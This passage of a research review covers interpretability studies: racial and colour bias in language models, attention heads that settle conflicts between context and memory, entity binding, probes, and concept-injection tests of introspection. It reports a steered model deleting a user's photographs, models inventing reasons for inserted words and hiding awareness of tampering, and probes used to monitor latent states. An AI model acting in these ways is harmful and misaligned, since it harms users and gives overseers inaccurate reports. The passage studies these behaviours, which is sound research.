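The results contradict the first explanation but fit both of the others fairly well. The connotations of colour don't explain why the score for names fell below 50%, but guardrails that favour Black people could, even without an underlying stereotype. The guardrail hypothesis fits the colour sentence less well, because a racial stereotype would have to determine nearly every answer even though the prompt says the words are colours and the activations are mostly consistent with that.

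The interventions don't distinguish between these two explanations either. Replacing the colour sense of "black" with the racial one would remove the colour's connotations, so the score would fall even without guardrails. In that case, the intervention would have changed the question's subject, and the model would have had no racial prejudice to correct in the original prompt.

Sun and colleagues reply that an association counts as biased if someone could plausibly interpret it as racial, even if the speaker claims to mean no harm. This is a reasonable standard for a model's output, since many people would be right to object to a list that puts "black" beside "guilty" and "white" beside "innocent". But it doesn't explain what produced the list, and it is hard to apply when the prompt has said that the words are only colours. Sun and colleagues leave open why the models link the colour black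 with negative concepts.

*Sense Embeddings are also Biased* (Zhou, Kaneko and Bollegala, 2022) separates the senses more directly by keeping the word "black" and changing the noun after it. It compares sentences such as "Black people are arrogant" and "Black people are friendly" for the racial sense, and "The black dress is ugly" and "The black dress is elegant" for the colour. If a model preferred the unpleasant ending as strongly for dresses as for people, the colour's connotations could explain the preference. Names are a weaker control because they replace the word altogether. Zhou and colleagues designed the test for models like BERT, but the same sentences would work with Llama.

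### Do other models show the same pattern?

The difference between words and names also appears in other model families. The table shows Word Association Test scores from the main experiment by Bai and colleagues. A score of 0 means no preference.

| Labels paired with good and bad words | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Average of eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dark" and "light" | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.781 |
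| "Black" and "white" | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.705 |
| Black and White Americans' names | −0.003 | −0.288 | −0.027 |

These results fit the colour objection, since "dark" and "light" scored even higher on average than "black" and "white". They also fit the guardrail hypothesis, because names identify people more clearly than colour words do. An earlier pilot found a moderate bias for names in GPT-4 (0.321), so the near-zero scores may depend on the version of the model or the test. Bai and colleagues tested only aligned models and did not examine activations, so their study can't show whether alignment changed how the models represented race.

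Llama may also be more prone to implicit bias than other models. On *ImplicitBBQ* (2026), a benchmark that indicates people's groups through their characteristics, Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.39 for bias, compared with 0.23 for Mistral-7B and 0.28 for Phi-4-mini. The three commercial models tested scored close to zero.

Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Redirected, Not Removed*, tested seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Their figures only partly support their conclusion that alignment suppresses stereotypes when a prompt looks like a bias test and leaves them intact elsewhere. The models refused 16.1% of prompts that openly asked them to choose between groups, and 9.7% of prompts that asked them to complete a sentence. But when they did answer, they chose the stereotyped option more often when openly asked to choose (98.0%) than when completing a sentence (81.5%).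 Alignment seems to have made the models more willing to refuse an obvious test without making their answers to it fairer. The study included no base models and didn't compare race with colour, so it doesn't replicate the central claim of *Aligned but Blind*.

### When registering a group helps and when it hurts

Sun and colleagues conclude from their interventions that a model that doesn't represent race may be unable to recognise a racial stereotype. This is a risk when developers try to reduce bias by removing sensitive concepts from a model, as they often do. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) makes the related point that a model with no implicit bias at all may be unable to detect stereotypes.

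Whether registering a group helps seems to depend on what the model has learned to do with that information. In the hiring study by Wang and colleagues, the prompts explicitly stated each candidate's race, gender and disability. In the paired models, alignment increased the advantage of Black candidates over otherwise identical White ones from about 2% to about 10%. This fits the below-chance score for names in Llama. But alignment also increased the disadvantage of disabled candidates from about 3% to about 8%, although the prompts stated disability just as clearly. In the safety examples used to align Olmo 3, the one family with fully public training data, content that advocated equality for disabled people was 40% less common than similar content about race. This may explain the difference, but the study didn't test it by changing the data.

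Registering race can also lead a model to disregard what someone says. Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, gave models from OpenAI and Anthropic a game with two urns, one containing mostly red chips and the other mostly blue. The model had to judge which urn was in use, partly from another participant's report of a chip's colour. It first estimated the probability that the report was accurate. An estimate of 50% makes the report uninformative, because a false report is then as likely as a true one.

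Models often gave exactly this estimate and explained that they were ignoring the participant's race. In the model with the largest gap, this happened in 46% of sessions with a participant described as Black and 9% with one described as white. Suppose the model trusted both participants at 80% whenever it did assess them. Its average trust would then be 66% for the Black participant and 77% for the white one:

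0.54 × 80% + 0.46 × 50% ≈ 66%

0.91 × 80% + 0.09 × 50% ≈ 77%

In the actual experiment, models trusted Black participants slightly more than white ones when assessing them, so an audit that left out the other sessions would miss the problem. Models cited race when the description was "Black", but not when it was the Spanish equivalent, "negro". This is some evidence against the idea that representing race is enough to activate guardrails, unless the models failed to represent race in the Spanish prompts.

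Warning the models that reports were sometimes inaccurate roughly doubled how often they declined to assess participants. Feedback worked better than the warning. Arnold and colleagues ran a twelve-round version in which they told five models after each round whether the report had been true. By the last rounds, four of the five had a gap in trust of less than two percentage points between Black and white participants with identical records.

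## What happens inside the model when context and association compete?

If a prompt states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for the capital of Poland, the model can draw "London" from the context or "Warsaw" from its training. It can answer with either word only if information about that word reaches the last position of the prompt, because the activation there determines the next word. Researchers have traced how this information reaches the last position in small and medium-sized models, and have changed the answer by intervening along that path.

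Tracing is possible because a transformer builds its activations by addition. Each layer has attention heads and a feed-forward block, which works on one position at a time. Both add their output to the activation from the layer below:

activation after the layer = activation before it + attention output + feed-forward output

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final sum by a fixed matrix to get the logits. Researchers can multiply a single head's output by the same matrix to estimate how much that head adds to the logit for "London" or "Warsaw". The estimate can be misleading, especially in early layers, so they also alter the head and see whether the answer changes.

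### Heads that recall and heads that copy

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, paired 248 countries with false capitals and examined all 384 attention heads of Pythia-1.4b, a base model. Some heads consistently promoted the memorised capital, and others the one in the prompt. Yu and colleagues then multiplied the output of one head that promoted memorised capitals by −0.7, so that it suppressed them instead. Answers from the prompt rose from 26% to 86%, and memorised answers fell from 43% to 4%.

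Before this change, the model gave the memorised capital more often for countries that were common in its training text. Afterwards the effect of frequency disappeared, which suggests that much of it had passed through this head. But the head mainly promotes geographical words and doesn't switch the model between memory and context in general. Strengthening it raised memorised answers only to 50%. When Yu and colleagues reversed it on a wider range of facts, such as which company makes a product, memorised answers and answers from the context both became rarer.

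*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) traces the order of events in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using the example of a prompt which states that the capital of France is Rome. In early layers, feed-forward blocks enrich the activations of the prompt's words. Attention then carries the question to the last position. In later layers, memory heads draw "Paris" mainly from the country's name, while context heads copy "Rome" from the false statement. When the model was going to answer "Paris", cutting the last position off from "Rome" made "Paris" more likely, and cutting it off from "France" in the statement made "Paris" less likely.

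The model can also produce the same answer in a different way. When the prompt contained both a true and a false statement about the capital, GPT-2 XL gave the true answer 97.6% of the time. In this case it copied "Paris" from the true statement rather than drawing it from the country's name.

Jin and colleagues next removed whole groups of heads. The table gives the share of answers from memory on the questions about capitals.

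| Model | Unchanged | Told to answer from memory | Context heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 59.2% | 12.5% | 97.9% |
| GPT-J | 37.5% | 29.8% | 93.3% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 46.3% | 36.0% | 98.1% |

In these base models, the instruction reduced the use of memory. Across eight models with up to 13 billion parameters, removing attention heads raised the average use of memory from 49.7% to 93.7%, or the use of context from 50.3% to 88.8%, depending on which heads were removed. The effect extended beyond questions about capitals. In LLaMA2-7B, removing the same context heads raised memorised answers about official languages from 18.8% to 73.7%. Jin and colleagues did not test what other abilities the models lost when these heads were removed.

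Models recall a fact by combining several contributions. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) studied prompts such as an athlete's name followed by "plays the sport of". Some attention heads attend to the name and promote facts about that person, including irrelevant ones. Others attend to the relation and promote many sports. The right answer gets support from both. Because these contributions are added together, a learned association can reduce the target's support without deciding the answer, which is how interference appears in the model's outputs.

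### Winning by suppression

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, found that some attention heads favour a memorised word mainly by suppressing the competing word from the context. Their prompts had the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small, with 117 million parameters, continued with the false answer 96% of the time. The two heads that most favoured "Apple" attended to the word "Google" and lowered its logit, but did little to raise the logit of "Apple".

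When Ortu and colleagues multiplied these two heads' attention to the false answer by five, the share of correct answers rose from 4% to 50%. The same change to three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised it from 30% to 50%.

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the work and found a flaw in the data. Even without a false statement in the prompt, GPT-2 small ranked the correct answer first for only 5,179 of the 10,000 facts, so for the rest there was little memory to compete with the false statement. After removing the unsuitable items, they confirmed the main results, but not the claim that the fact starts out in the subject's activation. Over half of the prompts were about cars and computers, with subjects such as "Microsoft Office 2007" that contain the answer.

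They also replaced the repeated sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?" The percentages below are calculated from their counts for GPT-2 small.

| Prompt | Heads | False answer | Correct answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence repeated | Unchanged | 95.0% | 5.0% | 0% |
| Sentence repeated | Strengthened | 52.1% | 44.6% | 3.3% |
| Question | Unchanged | 50.2% | 49.8% | 0% |
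| Question | Strengthened | 4.0% | 63.5% | 32.4% |

(The zeros are there because the researchers kept only prompts that got one of the two answers before they changed the heads.)

Rewording the prompt helped about as much as changing the heads, so much of GPT-2's preference for the false answer had come from completing a repeated sentence. The word "Redefine" contributed little, since GPT-2 repeated the false claim only slightly more often with "Fact Check" or "Review" in its place. In the last row, suppression nearly eliminated the false answer, but GPT-2 usually replaced it with another wrong word instead of the correct one.

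The results are less clear in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. Dotsinski and colleagues found one head that strongly favoured the false answer, but switching it off, or strengthening the two heads that most favoured the correct answer, raised correct answers only from 15% to 22%. Either more heads influence the answer in this model or the method of measuring their contributions misses the important ones.

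### A direction that sets the choice

The base models that Jin and colleagues tested did not reliably follow an instruction about which source to use. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) examined how a model can follow such an instruction. Each prompt told the model either to ignore the context or to listen only to it. Given the same false statement, the model had to answer "Paris" under one instruction and "London" under the other, and the pair counted as correct only if both answers were correct.

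Researchers first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer from either the context or its memory, as instructed. They then copied attention outputs at the last position from a run with one instruction into a run with the other. Copying the outputs from layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer. When the switch was from memory to context, the new answer became likely only after layer 24. The middle layers therefore seem to determine which source the model uses, and later layers seem to retrieve the answer.

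Minder and colleagues then looked for a single direction in the activations at layer 16 that carries this choice. If *h* is the activation and *u* is a direction of length 1, the dot product *u · h* measures how far *h* extends along *u*. They replaced that part with a fixed amount *c* and left the rest alone:

new h = h − (u · h)u + c u

With the written instruction deleted and *c* set to 6 for context and −6 for memory, the trained model got 83% of pairs right, compared with 95% when it had the instruction. The same direction also worked in the version without the extra training, which got 73% of pairs right, far more than it did with written instructions. That version could evidently answer from either source, but written instructions did not reliably make it use the right one. This may be part of why models use definitions and passages that a prompt tells them to ignore, though the experiment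 did not include those tasks.

Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B. Across versions of Llama, the models that did better on the task also separated the two instructions more widely along the direction (a correlation of 0.91), so the direction matters even when researchers don't manipulate it. It is most effective when the model can copy the answer from the context. Models did worse when they had to use a statement such as "5 + 1 = 8" to work out a longer sum.

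### Restoring the lead of a redefined word

Wang's tests with a neutral control showed that a familiar word weakens the meaning supplied by a definition. Wang also asked which activations could reverse this effect, using opposites framed as a game. In the conflict prompt, "small" means "big" in this game, and the model must give a synonym of "small". The distractor is "tiny". The neutral prompt again replaces "small" with a weakly associated word.

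Wang copied activations from the neutral run into the conflict run at three positions: the word being defined ("small"), its target in the definition ("big"), and the later query word ("small" again). The result is a recovery score based on M, the logit of the target minus the logit of the distractor:

R = (M after patching − M in the conflict prompt) / (M in the neutral prompt − M in the conflict prompt)

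If M is 6 in the conflict prompt, 10 in the neutral prompt and 9 after patching, R is 3/4, so patching restored three quarters of the drop in M. A negative R means that patching lowered M further.

| Model | All three positions | Best two positions | Target's activation from another item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.99 | 0.89 | −4.26 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, aligned | 0.92 | 0.59 | −0.62 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.05 | 0.69 | −0.54 |
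| Gemma-2-2B, aligned | 1.04 | 0.68 | −2.43 |
| OLMo-1B | 1.06 | 0.87 | −1.14 |

Patching all three positions restored nearly everything, with R between 0.92 and 1.06. The best pair to patch was always the defined word and the query word. Patching only one of these can do harm. In the base version of Qwen, R was −2.46 with only the defined word patched and −2.35 with only the query word patched, probably because the word in the question then no longer matches the word in the definition.

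Recovery from the defined word and the query word isn't very surprising, because these are the two words that differ between the prompts, and patching them in an early layer is close to replacing the words themselves. Recovery from "big" is more informative, because the word is the same in both prompts and its activation differs only because of what came before it.

To test whether that activation mattered, Wang kept the other two patches but took the patch for "big" from a different item, the donor. This swap lowered recovery in all 142 cases, and average recovery was negative in every model. Separating the two logits shows why. The figures are changes from the conflict prompt, in nats.

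| Model and patch | Target | Distractor | Target's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, same item | +0.17 | −3.72 | +3.89 |
| Gemma-2-2B, donor swap | −8.04 | −6.02 | −2.03 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, same item | −1.39 | −3.13 | +1.74 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, donor swap | −12.79 | −5.34 | −7.45 |

Weakening a learned association is of little use if the context's answer also loses support. The donor swap failed because it lowered "big", the context's answer, even more than it lowered the distractor, "tiny". It lowered "tiny" more than the successful patch did, so measuring only that word would have made it look like the better intervention. The GPT-2 experiment with questions had a similar problem, since suppressing "Google" often led to an answer other than "Apple".

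It is less certain what the donor swap removed, because the donor item usually had a different target. If the donor came from a prompt in which "hot" means "cold", the swap removed both the link between "small" and "big" and much of the information about the word "big" itself. A donor with the same target but a different defined word would separate these two effects. The experiment also covers only items that had already shown interference, and only opposites, the one group in which a stronger prior did not predict more interference. It therefore can't explain why strong associations interfere more with other kinds of definition.

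### Which attribute belongs to whom

A definition links one word to another, and a text about several people requires many such links at once. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) studies these links with short texts, such as one in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, without naming either city. To name Bob's city, a model has to connect Bob with Thailand and not with France. This is called binding, and the two texts about Daniel and Maria also require it, because a model has to connect "nurse" and "patient" with the right people.

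Their explanation is that the model adds a kind of tag to the activations. Alice and France get one tag, and Bob and Thailand get another. For the name *e* and the country *a* in pair number *k*:

activation of the name = f(e) + b(k)

activation of the country = g(a) + d(k)

Here *f* and *g* represent the words, and *b* and *d* are the tags. The tags depend on the pair, not on the words in it. When a question mentions Bob, the model looks for the country whose tag goes with Bob's.

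If this is right, swapping the tags should swap the model's answers. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two tags by averaging over many texts, then added it to one country's activation and subtracted it from the other's. The table shows how often a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model still answered according to the original text.

| Tags exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
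|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries only | 0% | 3% |
| Names only | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping one set of tags reversed the pairing almost completely, and swapping both restored it. Random changes of the same kind had almost no effect. This is strong evidence that the model uses the tags, at least for two pairs in a simple text. Feng and Steinhardt found the mechanism in every sufficiently large Pythia and LLaMA model they tested, but in one question-answering task the model used another method.

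Models use more than one method to match paired words in longer lists. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on ten binding tasks. Looking up a pair by its position worked well near the beginning and end of a list but became unreliable in the middle. There the models also relied on the words themselves, either using the paired word as a cue or pointing directly to the answer. A model may therefore bind Daniel to "nurse" correctly in a two-person text but fail to do so in a long one.

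### Information present and information used

Exchanging tags shows what information the model uses, while a probe tests what information its activations contain. As *Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) describes, researchers label a set of texts and train a small classifier to predict the labels from the model's activations. If the classifier succeeds on new texts, the activations contain information about the label. An early example, *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021), used texts about beakers of coloured liquid and tried to predict each beaker's final contents from the activations.

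A probe can succeed even if the model never uses the information. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) contrasts earlier probing successes with models' predictions, which suggested that the models were "either not capturing the world state or not using it". A probe can also score well by always giving the most common answer. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026), a text moves objects among seven boxes, each holding at most three. A probe that always answers "not in this box" would usually be right, so the researchers also scored only the objects that the text mentions. Llama-3.1-70B did not consistently encode the contents of all the boxes at the last token position. But the facts may still be available at earlier positions, where the model can look them up when a question requires them.

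Propositional probes use binding to read whole statements from a model's activations. Given the text "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist," the probes in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2025) detect the names and occupations, then pair them by comparing the part of each activation that carries binding. In one test, gender bias led the model to give unfaithful answers, but the statements the probes recovered remained faithful to the text.

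This makes it unlikely that the model had failed to take in the sentence. Its activations represented the stated fact, which meets one condition for awareness in the working sense, but its answer did not depend on that fact enough to override the stereotyped association. The fact may still have had some influence. One could test this by swapping the two people's binding tags and measuring whether the odds of the stereotyped answer change. Sun and colleagues' experiments on "black" and "white" combined the two approaches by estimating which sense an activation carried and then replacing that activation.

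Interventions also have weaknesses. A large enough change can force an answer by putting the model into a state that no ordinary prompt produces, so controls matter, such as the random changes in the binding experiment. Removing a head shows that the answer depended on it, but not what information it carried.

### Interpreting a word too late

*Racing Thoughts* (Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun, 2024) proposes that a model can represent something correctly and still not use it because the information sometimes arrives too late. The paper opens with a conversation in which John is going fishing and walks to the bank. Google's Gemini answered that there was water there, but when the user asked whether John could use an ATM at this bank, it answered yes.

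The activation for "bank" starts out the same in every sentence, and attention to "fishing" changes it over several layers until it represents a river bank. The words of the question pass through the same layers at the same time. In layer 15, they can read only the activation for "bank" from the end of layer 14. If that activation doesn't represent a river bank until layer 25, the question's words have already used the unresolved version, and the model can't send the updated one back to earlier layers.

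Lepori and colleagues tested this mainly on Gemma-2-9B, an aligned model. Each prompt contained a cue ("I am holding a fishing rod"), the sentence "I see a bank", and up to five unrelated sentences from Wikipedia. The model had to say whether the bank was a geographical feature and, separately, whether it was a financial institution. It got credit only if both answers were right, so guessing would score 25%. The model did almost perfectly without the unrelated sentences and much worse with them. The same happened with renamed capital cities, and with people described by profession whose gender the text revealed, as in "The soldier is somebody's grandmother".

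The model's final answer became detectable around layer 20. Blocking attention to the cue lowered accuracy only in roughly the first half of the layers, so attention to the cue after that did not help the model answer correctly. Lepori and colleagues also inserted the activation for "bank" into a prompt that asked the model to describe it. When the original text included unrelated sentences, the right sense appeared in later layers, and in some failures it never appeared.

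They then tried to repair the errors:

- They copied the activation for "bank" from a prompt without unrelated sentences into the same layer of a prompt with them. Accuracy rose.
- They copied the activation from a late layer to an early layer of the same prompt. Accuracy rose again, even though this added nothing from outside the prompt.
- They repeated the second change but held the copied activation fixed through the layers in between, so that it got no extra processing. The improvement was similar.
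- They added random noise to the activation. Accuracy rose only slightly.

The second and third results are the best evidence for the account, because the late activation already contained something useful that the model had not used in time. The size of the gains is harder to interpret, because the researchers tried many combinations of layers for each question and counted a success if any worked. They ran the same search with random noise, so luck alone can't explain the difference, but a practical repair would have to choose the right word and layers in advance.

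Lepori and colleagues do not claim that timing explains every such error. A stereotype may also determine the answer because the heads that promote it contribute more to the final sum, as in the conflicts over capitals. The remedy depends on the cause. If the model works out the sense of "bank" too late, having it write "John is at a river bank" before it answers should help, because it can then use that conclusion from the earliest layers when it processes later words. If the association is stronger, the written sentence adds support for the right answer, but that support must still outweigh the association.

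## Do a model's statements about itself reflect its state or familiar wording?

A model's activations can hold a fact that its answer does not reflect. Asking the model what it represents may not reveal that fact, because models learn to talk about themselves from text. Axios' *Anthropic says its Claude models show signs of introspection* (2025) notes that this text includes many examples of people reflecting on their thoughts. The text also includes stories about thinking machines. A model asked about its thoughts will therefore give a fluent answer whether or not that answer describes anything inside it.

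A model's denial that it has thoughts is no more reliable than a claim that it does, because "As an AI, I don't have thoughts" is also familiar wording, and later training can reinforce it. Even a true statement may not depend on the model's current state. For example, a model can correctly call itself a transformer because training taught it the phrase.

Most of the tests so far changed the text and checked whether the model's answer changed to match. Testing a model's statements about itself requires changing its internal state instead, so researchers keep the prompt fixed, alter the model's activations, and check whether the statements change.

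### Inserting a concept

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic did this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, first published in October 2025. The method adds a pattern for one concept to the model's activations at one layer:

new activation = old activation + strength × concept vector

To get the vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded the model's activations after "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations after the same request about other words. This removes what the requests have in common and leaves roughly what is specific to bread.

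The prompt explained that a researcher could inject "thoughts" and would do so only on some trials. It then asked whether the model detected one and, if so, what it was about. The injection began just before this question and continued while the model answered.

Naming an injected concept is weak evidence that a model detected it, because a bread vector makes "bread" more likely in almost any answer. The model could begin "I am thinking about" and complete the sentence with the favoured word. But nothing about bread favours "yes" when the model is asked whether it detects an injected thought. Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model said it detected a thought before writing the word, and then named the right concept. Otherwise, the model might have noticed the injection by reading its own answer.

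Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 had the highest success rate, about 20% of trials at the most effective layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, no production model claimed to detect one, which puts the true false-alarm rate below about 3%. Some failures were odd. With the vector for "ocean" injected, one answer was "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

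In another experiment, Lindsey inserted a random word, such as "bread", as the model's own previous reply and asked whether it had meant to say that. Opus 4.1 usually answered that it was an accident. It did so less often when Lindsey had added a vector for "bread" to its activations before the reply, and it sometimes made up a reason for having thought of bread. Vectors for other words had less effect, as did adding the bread vector only after the reply. The model's claim that it meant to say the word therefore depended on its earlier activations, even though the explanation was invented.

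Lindsey also told models to think, or not to think, about a word such as "aquariums" while they copied an unrelated sentence. The activations during copying were closer to the "aquariums" vector when models were told to think about aquariums than when they were told not to. In most models, they were still closer than normal when told not to. The difference was much smaller or absent between sentences such as "I don't often think about aquariums" and their positive versions, so the effect depended on the instruction and not just the word "don't". A prompt can therefore change what a model represents without changing what it writes, but this may not require any ability to report on that representation.

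### Would the model have said yes anyway?

Injecting a vector might make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Lindsey checked this with unrelated questions that Opus 4.1 normally answers with "no", and found no increase in "yes". *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) tested small models by comparing the question about injected thoughts with a factual question whose answer is "no", using 40 combinations of layer and strength. Injection moved both answers towards "yes" by almost exactly the same amount, so a "yes" from these models is not evidence that they detected anything.

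Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two very large open models. At the best layers, Qwen3-235B claimed to detect a thought in 54% of usable answers and Llama 3.1 405B in 32%. Neither model claimed to detect one when nothing had been injected, though there were only 30 and 50 such trials.

Their control questions were closer to the original question. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to answer "yes" when asked whether another model had received a thought as when asked whether it had received one itself. Even at a layer where the two rates differed clearly, injection led it to answer "yes" in 29% of trials when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It still answered "yes" more often when asked whether it had received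 a thought, so going along with a strange scenario explains only part of the effect at that layer.

Later training strongly affects the result. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that the base version of Gemma 3 27B claimed to detect a thought in about 40% of trials, whether or not one had been injected. The aligned version had no false alarms but detected only 10.8% of injections in one test. Removing a direction in its activations that drives refusals raised detection to 63.8% and false alarms to 7.3%. Many of its denials evidently came from a learned reluctance rather than the lack of an internal signal.

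The wording of the prompt matters too. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept vector while the model processed an earlier exchange, then removed it before asking the model about the injection. They fixed the model's reply in that exchange in advance, so it contained no clue about the concept. In some trials, the prompt also included a document explaining how a transformer could access its earlier states. The table shows accuracy averaged over trials with and without an injection, where chance is 50%.

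| Model | Without the document | With the document |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |

The document helped both Qwen models but lowered Llama's performance to below chance. For the smaller Qwen model, a vaguer question about whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" worked even better. Accuracy was 68% with no document and 84% with meaningless filler text of the same length. No one has a good explanation for this, and it makes any single detection rate hard to interpret.

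### What does the "yes" refer to?

When Qwen3-235B named the wrong concept, it said "apple" in 3,542 of 4,733 cases (75%). If it had partly recognised the concepts, its wrong guesses should have been related to them. Lederman and Mahowald also tried ending the injection before the model began its answer. The model detected the injection almost as often, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was in a middle or late layer. They conclude that models can detect that something is unusual without knowing what it is, and that the continuing injection then makes them more likely to say the right word.

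Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found more information about the concept when they looked inside Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They listed nine concepts in random order, asked for the number of the injected one, and read the model's preferred answer from a layer near the end. In the best condition, it identified "programming" almost every time and "death" in 89% of trials, but never "cats" or "bread". A simple tendency to write the word can't explain these results, because the vector was no longer present and the answer was a number. However, the researchers acknowledge that traces of the concept may just have persisted in the activations.

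In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested whether models can tell an injection from an unusual prompt. They added a condition in which they injected nothing but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. When the only options were an injected thought or nothing, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injected thought in this condition too. With a third option for manipulation through the text, Llama performed near chance and mostly chose injection, while Qwen strongly tended to report no intervention.

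These models' reports track something unusual rather than injection in particular. But a prompt about an obsession also changes the activations, so a model that answers "injection" may be right that its state is unusual but wrong about the cause.

A task with more possible answers avoids the bias towards answering "yes". In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave models a fixed text with ten labelled positions, injected a concept at one position or at none, and asked the model to name the position or answer "none". A random guess among the positions would be right 10% of the time.

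| Model | Right position, with an injection | "None", without an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |

Random vectors of the same size left accuracy below chance, so the size of the disturbance alone doesn't explain the result. The researchers also traced part of the path to the answer to one or two attention heads. When they made these heads attend to a different position, the models most often named that position. The text was the same in every case, so this is good evidence that the reports depend on an internal change.

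The percentages are inflated, however, because Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that models had located best in a preliminary test. Results also varied with the labels. When the digits labelling the positions were in random order, Llama named a position in 87% of the trials without an injection.

### States that affect behaviour but not the report

Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, tested a direction that other researchers had found by comparing descriptions of pain with descriptions of fear, sadness and other feelings. Ferrara added it to the activations of three open models while they did neutral tasks, then asked them whether anything had changed. As a control, Ferrara showed each model the same altered answer without adding the direction. If a model named pain in both cases, it could have inferred this from the text.

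Qwen2.5-32B never named pain in 2,880 trials with an added direction. The 7- and 8-billion-parameter models almost never named an added emotion unless they also named it from the text alone. Yet a probe could distinguish pain from sadness in the activations with 98% to 100% accuracy. The state also affected choices. When Qwen2.5-32B could either delete a user's photographs or turn on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials with the pain direction and in 16% to 29% with the sadness direction.

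"Pain" may be the wrong name for this direction. When the models completed "I feel:", it made them write words such as "guilty" and "worthless", and none of the 160 completions mentioned physical pain. A model might therefore have been right not to call this state pain. But Qwen2.5-32B, without the extra training that some versions had, answered that nothing had changed in all 17,640 of its reports, which a wrong name can't explain. After a small amount of training, the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models reported the state correctly on every new task, so the information was available to them but they didn't use it by default.

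*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) replaced a word in the answers of 19 models as they were writing them. All 19 then assigned lower probabilities to the next words, so each had registered the change, but almost none reported tampering. Models that mentioned the odd word explained it as a typo, a joke or a mistake in the user's question.

Some internal states may be easier to report than others. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a small set of patterns in Claude, each linked to a word, that the model can report and can strengthen or weaken on request. The model is less able to report its other representations. Outsiders can't easily check these findings. In *LLM Introspection* (2026), Shiller reran the injection experiments on a wide range of models and called the results "fairly messy". Shiller concludes that other factors can account for much of the apparent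 introspection, but that only developers can examine the most promising models in this way.

### When is "introspection" the right word?

Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose that a report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause it. This definition excludes stock self-descriptions, even accurate ones. Song and colleagues reply that it is still too broad, because a model could meet it by inferring its state from its own transcript, as any outsider could. For them, a report is introspective only if it comes from a process more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same computation or less.

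Lindsey prefers this stricter definition and adds that the model must represent the fact that it has a certain thought before reporting it. Lindsey concedes that the experiments don't show this directly. Singh and colleagues explain why reliable reports aren't enough to show it. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some number passed a threshold might never be wrong, but it would not be monitoring its own thoughts in any interesting sense. Zou and colleagues are willing to call the detection of an internal change introspective, provided the report depends on the change and is more than a direct translation of it into words. The two groups disagree mainly about what should count as introspective.

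Older work used the term "introspection" for a model's knowledge of its own habits. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. They found that a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on that behaviour did. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) likewise reports that leading models have privileged access to their own tendencies. Lindsey would call this self-modelling, since it concerns what a model would do and not its present state.

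A model's reports about which source its answer came from need particular care. In one test, models had to predict how strongly they favoured a remembered answer, such as "Paris", over a false one in the prompt, such as "Rome". Llama 3 70B chose the right one of three strength categories 46% of the time. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the fixed lists of numbers that represent "France" and "Rome" at the start of processing, without the rest of the prompt, and it scored 50%. So the model could have done as well by knowing which countries and cities are famous.

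These tests measure whether a model's report depends on an internal state, not whether the model has conscious experience. What a positive result implies about consciousness depends on the theory. Introspection is relevant under higher-order theories, which hold that a conscious mind must represent its own states, but it may be irrelevant under theories that tie consciousness to biology.

### "This looks like a test"

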